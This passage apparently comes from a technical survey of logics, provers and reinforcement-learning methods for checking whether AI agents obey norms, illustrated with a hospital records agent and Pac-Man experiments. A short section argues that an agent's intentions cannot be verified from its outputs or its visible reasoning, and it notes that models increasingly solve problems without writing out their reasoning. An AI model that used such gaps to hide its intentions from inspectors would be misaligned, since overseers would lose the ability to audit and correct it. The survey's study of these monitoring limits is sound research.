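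They illustrate the algorithm with a small version of the calculus that has operators for belief (B), obligation (O) and goals (G). Suppose the hospital wants to prove that its agent alerts security, and has these premises, with the times left out:

1. B(agent, i): the agent believes that the caller is an impostor.
2. B(agent, O(agent, i, w)): it believes that if the caller is an impostor, it ought to withhold the record.
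3. G(agent, w) → alert: if its goal is to withhold the record, it alerts security.

In the first round, the first-order prover receives p, q and g → alert, from which it can't derive "alert". ShadowProver then goes back to the original formulas and applies the modal rules. Under one of these rules, an agent has a goal if it believes both that it ought to pursue that goal in a certain situation and that it is in that situation. This adds G(agent, w), so in the second round the prover also receives g and derives "alert".

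The small version has no rule for concluding that an agent achieves a goal because it has that goal. A log entry that shows a deliberate breach therefore doesn't make the theory inconsistent, whereas it does in the full calculus.

*Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019) includes a theorem that every inference by rules of this kind has a corresponding first-order inference, provided a program can recognise correct uses of the rules. So first-order logic can in principle reproduce anything the calculus proves, and the benefit of shadowing is speed.

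According to Govindarajulu and colleagues, a logic for ethical theories needs several operators with times attached, quantifiers, and a way to express an agent's beliefs about itself *as itself*. An agent might read in a log that agent 7 leaked a record but not realise that it is agent 7. The small version lacks only a way to express this kind of belief. They also want a prover to handle simple arithmetic and causation, to explain its reasoning in a form that people can verify, and to find the most ethical action as well as test a proposed one. They say their algorithm meets some of these requirements.

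### What a failed proof shows

The published algorithm returns "fail" if the first-order prover finds no proof and the modal rules have nothing to add. It assumes that the prover reports failure whenever no proof exists. No program can always do this, because first-order logic is undecidable, so in practice the prover needs a time limit. The modal rules may also never run out of formulas to add, because beliefs carry forward to infinitely many later times.

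Govindarajulu and colleagues also leave for future work the proofs that the algorithm is sound (it derives only what the rules allow) and complete (it derives everything they allow). A failed search therefore doesn't establish that the conjecture is unprovable, and it gives the user no countermodel to inspect. By contrast, when Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm for STIT fails to find a proof, it yields a countermodel. Their algorithm needs a special check for loops, because some searches would otherwise never end.

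The difference matters for safety because two of the double-effect conditions require that there be no proof that the action is forbidden and no proof that the agent intends a bad effect. A program that treats a timeout as the absence of a proof will permit more actions the less time it has. A hospital should instead treat a timeout as an unanswered question and refer the case to a person. Even a perfect prover would permit a forbidden action if nobody had entered the prohibition.

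### Reading off an intention

Checking the condition about bad effects also requires knowing what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. The second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the second car's action violates the doctrine of double effect. Since the cars do the same thing in the same situation, a log of their movements can't be used to tell them apart.

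Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set a "gray box" requirement, under which an inspector must be able to establish at any time what the system intends and does not intend, and which actions are not forbidden to it. They conclude that systems that reveal only their inputs and outputs are "impossible to verify". An inspector could ask such a system to state its intentions, but the check would then depend on the system reporting them truthfully.

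They also reject inferring intentions from a utility function. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to do it because they know it is out of reach.

Some software meets the requirement easily. A classical planning program receives its goal as an explicit formula and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it, so an inspector can read the goal. An agent that maximises a reward needs more preparation. Its designers would have to specify which states the agent is trying to reach. They would also have to divide each state into separate facts, so that one can tell good effects from bad ones.

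For an agent built on a language model, an inspector can read the instructions, the visible reasoning and the tool calls. The instructions show what somebody asked the agent to do, which may differ from what it is trying to do. The visible reasoning is close to the self-report that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord distrust, and evaluations in 2026 found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Access to the model's weights does not meet the requirement either, unless someone can translate the weights into statements such as "the agent intends that the record leaks".

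Designers can avoid part of the problem by using the language model only to translate requests into goals and having a planning program choose the actions. The log then contains each goal as a formula. But the translation can be wrong, so the planner might correctly pursue a goal the user didn't want.

### A model checker for intentions

Model checking can handle intention in principle. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025) adds operators for belief, preference and intention to the branching-time logic CTL. It gives a model-checking algorithm and a complete proof system for the resulting logic, BPICTL, and shows that the logic is decidable.

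Belief has the usual possible-worlds semantics. For preference and intention, Cao uses neighbourhood semantics, which is also used in logics for conflicting duties. For each state, the model must therefore list the sets of states that the agent prefers and the sets that it intends. The formula I φ, "the agent intends φ", is true in a state if that state's intention list includes the set of all states where φ is true.

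Consider a model with the states Waiting, Delivered and Leaked. In Waiting, the agent emails a record to an address that may be wrong, so either of the other states can follow. The norm is AG ¬I leaked, meaning that the agent does not intend a leak in any reachable state. Two agents differ only in their intentions, and neither has any in Delivered or Leaked:

| | Intention list in Waiting | Verdict |
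|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | {Delivered} | Complies |
| Agent 2 | {Leaked} | Breaks the norm |

The algorithm first finds the states where "leaked" is true, which gives the set {Leaked}. It then labels every state whose intention list contains exactly that set, and checks whether the agent can reach a labelled state. Each step is a lookup or a search through a finite diagram, so the algorithm always halts.

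The lists can be long, since a model with n states has 2^n sets of states. It would be easier to enter each intention as a formula and have a program compute the corresponding set. A planner's explicit goal is already a formula.

There is a mistake in the published axioms, however. They imply that no agent ever intends anything:

1. I φ (supposition)
2. B ¬φ (from 1, because agents believe that what they intend is not yet true)
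3. B(φ ↔ ⊥) (from 2, where ⊥ is a contradiction)
4. I ⊥ (from 1 and 3, because agents who intend one thing intend whatever they believe to be equivalent to it)
5. B EF ⊥ (from 4, because agents believe that what they intend can still come about)
6. Contradiction (from 5, because ⊥ can never come about and an agent's beliefs must be consistent)

Cao's only example model has an empty intention list in every state. The problem is the axiom used in line 4, which treats two statements as equivalent if the agent believes they have the same truth value now. Before the agent sends the email, it believes the record is neither delivered nor leaked, so if it intended the record to be delivered, it would also have to intend it to be leaked. A similar axiom for preference also leads to a contradiction.

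Limiting both axioms to logically equivalent statements removes the contradiction and allows the two agents in the table. The algorithm doesn't use these axioms, so it needs no changes, but Cao's proofs of completeness and decidability would have to be adapted.

The two agents have identical transitions, so the verdicts depend only on the intention lists. For an agent built on a language model, somebody would have to write both the state diagram and these lists by hand. The checker could then confirm that the description satisfies the norm, but not that the agent has the listed intentions.

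## How much survives in a smaller logic that solvers can handle?

Monodic fragments make reasoning decidable by limiting how quantifiers and operators combine. A more drastic approach drops quantifiers and limits what can appear inside the obligation operator. If the limits are well chosen, a solver for ordinary propositional logic can do the reasoning. Much of the recent work on this approach comes from one group at TU Wien.

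### Duties about single statements

Engesser and Ciabattoni write O for "obligatory" and F for "forbidden" (not "eventually", as in temporal logic). Each operator applies only to an atom (a statement without "and", "or" or "not") or to another norm. The logic allows "O mail" but not "O(mail ∨ burn)", so it cannot express the conclusion of Ross's paradox. A duty to do two things has to be written as two separate duties.

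With this restriction, a program can treat "O mail" as a propositional letter unrelated to "mail". Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that this treatment gives the same consequences as a weak neighbourhood logic that Brian Chellas designed to tolerate conflicts. No duty implies another, and "O mail" and "F mail" can both be true because they are different letters.

The formula s → O n doesn't adequately express a conditional norm, because it is true whenever s is false. The logic therefore has separate atoms for the norms an author has laid down, such as O(n | s), and one axiom for using them, which is that O n is true whenever O(n | s) and s are both true. Given Chisholm's or Forrester's sentences, this axiom yields the duty that arises when another duty is breached, without a contradiction.

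A program tests whether a rulebook is consistent by adding one instance of the axiom for each conditional norm and passing everything to a propositional solver. This is why satisfiability is only NP-complete. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 do not affect this or the other completeness results in this section, but they remove support for claims that NP-complete problems need exponential time.

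An extended version adds a belief operator B, which may appear in a norm's condition but not in its content. Engesser and Ciabattoni conjecture that satisfiability then becomes PSPACE-complete. Three of the hospital's rules can be written in this language. In a single request for record 17, let s mean that the agent sends the record to the caller, n that the agent schedules a notice to the patient, x that the caller is outside the care team, and i that the caller is an impostor.

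- Rule 1: F(s | x)
- Rule 2: O(n | s ∧ x)
- Rule 4: F(s | B i)

The logic can't represent time, so it can't express the one-day deadline. A more cautious version of Rule 4, F(s | ¬B¬i), forbids sending unless the agent believes the caller is not an impostor. Engesser and Ciabattoni use the same contrast for a car that must not move right if it can't rule out a cyclist there.

### Choosing the least serious breach

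Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision with the smallest total weight of violations. If the agent does not know whether a norm's condition holds, it assumes the worst case that its beliefs allow. Suppose the car has a duty of weight 1 to move right for an emergency vehicle, and a ban of weight 2 on moving right when a cyclist is there. If the car cannot tell whether there is a cyclist, it stays put, because staying violates a norm of weight 1 and moving might violate one of weight 2. If there is no cyclist, moving would have been better.

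Finding the worst case can require comparing many possible situations. This is unnecessary if the problem is *local*, meaning that every condition concerns the agent's own beliefs, and that the agent has a definite belief about whether each norm exists and about any content it does not control. Each decision then has a definite penalty, and a program can translate the choice in polynomial time into weighted partial MaxSAT. This problem contains hard propositional formulas and weighted soft ones. A solver looks for an assignment of truth values that makes all the hard formulas true and minimises the total weight of the false soft ones. If the agent's beliefs are also *truthful*, meaning correct, the best decision given its beliefs is also the best given the facts.

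To make the hospital's rules local, one replaces x with B x, and the s in rule 2's condition with B s, since the agent always knows its own decision. With only these rules the agent would simply send nothing, so suppose the hospital also requires it to send records to doctors treating a patient in an emergency: O(s | B e). The agent believes that the caller is such a doctor, from another hospital. It doesn't believe that the caller is an impostor, but can't rule it out. A hard constraint, n → s, excludes notices about leaks that never happened. Replacing each belief with its truth value leaves simple conditions for a violation, here with invented weights:

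| Norm | The agent violates it if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending (rule 1) | s | 5 |
| Duty to notify (rule 2) | s ∧ ¬n | 3 |
| Impostor rule (rule 4), as first written | Never | 20 |
| Impostor rule, cautious version | s | 20 |
| Emergency duty | ¬s | 10 |

The solver introduces a letter for each violation and a soft formula saying that the violation does not occur. Three decisions satisfy the hard constraint:

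| Decision | Cost with rule 4 as first written | Cost with the cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Send nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Send without a notice | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 + 20 = 28 |
| Send and notify | 5 | 5 + 20 = 25 |

With rule 4 as first written, the agent sends the record and notifies the patient, but with the cautious version it sends nothing. If the ban on sending weighed more than 10, the agent would send nothing under either version. Still, for any positive weights the hospital chooses, sending without a notice carries a higher penalty than sending with one. The duty to notify therefore still applies after the agent breaks the ban, which a single temporal formula for compliance could not ensure.

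Under the cautious version, an agent that can never completely rule out an impostor would refuse every emergency request, because neither the rule nor the worst-case assumption accounts for how unlikely an impostor is.

Making rule 1 local also changes its meaning. If a stranger tricks the agent into believing that they belong to the care team, sending the stranger the record violates F(s | x) but not F(s | B x). The theorem about truthful beliefs does not apply to this case, because it assumes that nobody has tricked the agent. Belief is the right condition for rule 4, but for rule 1 the hospital could use the local formula to choose actions and the original formula to audit them.

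Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, so nobody knows how well it scales. The example needs no solver, but 30 independent yes-or-no decisions would give about a billion combinations.

### What no longer fits

The logic cannot express a duty to hold a belief, or a ban on one, because the content of a norm may not contain B. It therefore cannot express the hospital's fifth rule, that no outsider may come to know of a test. An author could introduce a letter k for "the outsider knows" and write F k, but nothing in the logic would connect k with what the outsider has seen.

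A duty that leaves the agent a choice, such as notifying the patient by post or by courier, needs a small extra step. The author introduces a letter d for "delivers the notice", makes O d the duty, and adds the hard constraint d ↔ (post ∨ courier). Ross's paradox does not return, because a duty to use the post still doesn't imply O d.

The court order in rule 3 is harder to express. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving a more specific norm a higher weight than the general norm it overrides. This works when both norms are duties, but nobody can violate a permission, so a permission has no weight to set against the ban. Whoever writes the rules has to put the exception in the ban's condition instead.

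### Deadlines in answer set programming

Answer set programming can handle both exceptions and deadlines. An author writes if-then rules, and a solver computes *answer sets*, which are collections of conclusions, each supported by a rule. The language has two kinds of negation. ∼p means that there is evidence against p, while "not p" means only that there is no evidence for p, so a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. The newer eFLINT interpreter uses Clingo, an answer set solver.

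The logic DeoTEL adds obligation and time to this approach. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, define "p is permitted" as ∼F p, which requires evidence that p is not forbidden. The mere absence of a ban is "not F p". With P for permission, the hospital can write its ban and the court-order rule separately, where G means "always":

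- G((outside ∧ not P send) → F send)
- G(order → P send)

A later author can add another exception without editing the ban.

DeoTEL weakens the axiom that duties never conflict. "O p" (p is obligatory) and "F p" (p is forbidden) contradict each other only while it is undecided whether p happens. Soldà and colleagues test this on the gentle murder case, with an explicit rule that a duty to kill gently implies a duty to kill. When the agent kills at the second moment, the only conflict is that killing is then both forbidden and obligatory. DeoTEL accepts this because the ban has already been broken, so the program stays consistent. But it still follows from the program that the agent ought to kill, and an auditor who counted fulfilled duties would count the murder as one. Whoever writes the program could avoid this by leaving out the explicit rule, which DeoTEL does not require.

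For deadlines, DeoTEL uses special atoms called *repeaters*, which carry a norm from one moment to the next until a stopping condition is met or another rule cancels them. The hospital's second rule becomes

G((send ∧ outside) → A(notify, day-over))

where A(notify, day-over) is a repeater for an achievement obligation. It works as follows:

1. A leak switches the repeater on.
2. The repeater continues for as long as there is no notice and the day is not over.
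3. At the moment when either of these changes, the program derives O notify.
4. If the agent gives notice at that moment, it fulfils the duty. If there is evidence that it does not, it violates the duty.

Each leak leads to one duty and one verdict. Soldà and colleagues chose this design because a duty to pay by January, written as an obligation about the future, implies a duty to pay by every later date. An auditor then could not tell how many duties someone had broken. The fourth step requires evidence that no notice was given, so the author also needs a rule that treats a notice missing from the log as not given. Repeaters are propositional, so two leaks with different deadlines need separate atoms.

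Deciding whether a DeoTEL theory has an answer set is EXPSPACE-complete, but the problem becomes easier under three restrictions. Rules may use the present to determine what holds at the next moment but not the reverse, conclusions may not contain "or", and no conclusion may support itself circularly. Checking a formula against such a program is PSPACE-complete, and the program has a polynomial-length translation into LTL. Soldà and colleagues say that every example in their paper fits these restrictions.

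This is consistent with the proof that no LTL formula behaves like an obligation, because that proof concerned runs that record only what happens. Here the runs also contain letters for the duties in force, and the LTL formula describes when each letter becomes true. The normative reasoning that Governatori wanted a logic to do is therefore part of the model checker's input.

DeoTEL has no weights, and in 2025 its designers were still planning to implement it. Others have used answer set programming (ASP) to rank breaches. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) gives each constraint a weight and a level, and the solver minimises violations at the highest level first. A hospital could use levels to ensure that no number of late notices outweighs one record sent to an impostor, which a single sum of weights cannot guarantee. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) instead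 treats obligations as constraints on possible worlds and disables the constraints that the agent has violated, so an auditor would presumably have to find the breach separately.

### A prover that guides learning

An agent that learns by trial and error has no list of decisions with known costs. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* connects such an agent to SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. This logic is small in the same sense as the others, because its duties concern only single statements and their negations, and SPINdle can compute all its conclusions in linear time.

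At each step, a program called the normative supervisor turns the agent's situation and the rulebook into a theory and runs SPINdle on it to find which actions are forbidden. The supervisor can use the result to filter out forbidden actions before the agent chooses, picking the least bad action if all are forbidden. It can also use the result during training, by giving the agent a penalty for each forbidden action. The agent then learns two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. It can combine them in a weighted sum or, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes, rank actions by violations and use reward only to break ties. With this ranking, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because doubling it doubles every estimate of violations and leaves their order unchanged.

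The experiments used a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost. The rulebook did not mention any ban on eating ghosts. Its rules were that Pac-Man must be benevolent, that eating a person is not benevolent, and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. SPINdle derived the ban from these. Each version of the agent played 1,000 test games:

| Use of the prover | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
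|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 0 |
| Penalties in training only | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The filter alone enforced the norm but made Pac-Man play badly, because the filter acts only when a breach is imminent and the agent never learns to plan around the ban. With both methods in use, Pac-Man ate only one ghost, by accident, when he ran into it just as it became edible.

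A larger maze exposed two problems. An agent that put avoiding violations above all else learned to stand still, because that was the only way to avoid all risk of a breach. The weighted sum worked better, cutting the number of ghosts eaten from about 1.7 per game to 0.03. But the agent still avoided blue ghosts when the rules were changed to permit eating them. Its inputs counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours, so it couldn't learn the exception. With separate inputs for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game. Similarly, a hospital agent could not learn rule 3, however well formalised, if its inputs didn't distinguish a court from an insurer.

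The method also fails on some duties that arise from a breach. Suppose an agent can take only one of three actions, ought to take the first, and ought to take the second if it doesn't take the first. The duty to take the first therefore makes the other two forbidden. Both receive the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer the second to the third.

### Penalties from priorities

Later work solves this problem by giving each norm its own penalty. It adapts the "restraining bolt", a science fiction device that *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) turned into a learning method. In that method, temporal formulas specify the behaviour that an outside authority wants from the agent. The version for norms uses the temporal formulas for breaches described earlier and no longer needs the prover.

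In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan show how to compute the penalties from a ranking of the norms, using multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). Their algorithm finds the policies that are best for some choice of penalties, picks the one that respects the ranking, and solves a linear program for the smallest penalties that make the agent prefer it. They prove that the resulting policy minimises expected violations of the most important norm, then of the next, and so on, with later violations counting for less.

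In one test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and went around the other, as the ranking required. An inspector who read the penalties as measures of importance would get the priorities backwards. The market penalty can presumably be small because the merchant also earns money selling its goods there.

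The same method can handle permissions and changes in the rules. The merchant is forbidden to cut wood, but after 15 steps it gains permission to do so if it has no wood. The permission carries a reward of 88.1, which cancels the ban's equal penalty. Since the agent keeps a separate estimate for each norm, its designers can also suspend a norm without retraining the agent from scratch.

Computing the penalties for the market example, with two norms on a small map, took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. Neufeld and colleagues therefore searched for penalties by trial and error when they moved to neural networks in their 2026 study. They also gave up the strict ranking of norms, because if avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage and Pac-Man should never move. Their scoring rule instead allows slightly more breaches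 of an important norm if that means far fewer breaches of a lesser one.

When eating ghosts was banned, these neural network agents averaged fewer than 0.01 violations per game, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for two methods that plan with answer set programming. The results were closer when eating blue ghosts was permitted, with averages of 0.02 to 0.05 for the neural networks and 0.03 and 0.05 for the planning methods. The neural networks had more training, but the planning methods needed an abstract model of the game and could handle only maintenance obligations.

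All these numbers depend on a program that tells the agent which basic statements are true, such as whether it has just eaten a ghost. When the researchers trained agents on images of the game, they still supplied this information. The agents learned the simple bans, but training failed on the rulebooks that combined a deadline with a conflicting ban. The researchers attribute this failure to the delay between the agent's failure to act and the penalty at the deadline. The hospital's duty to notify a patient within a day involves a similar delay.
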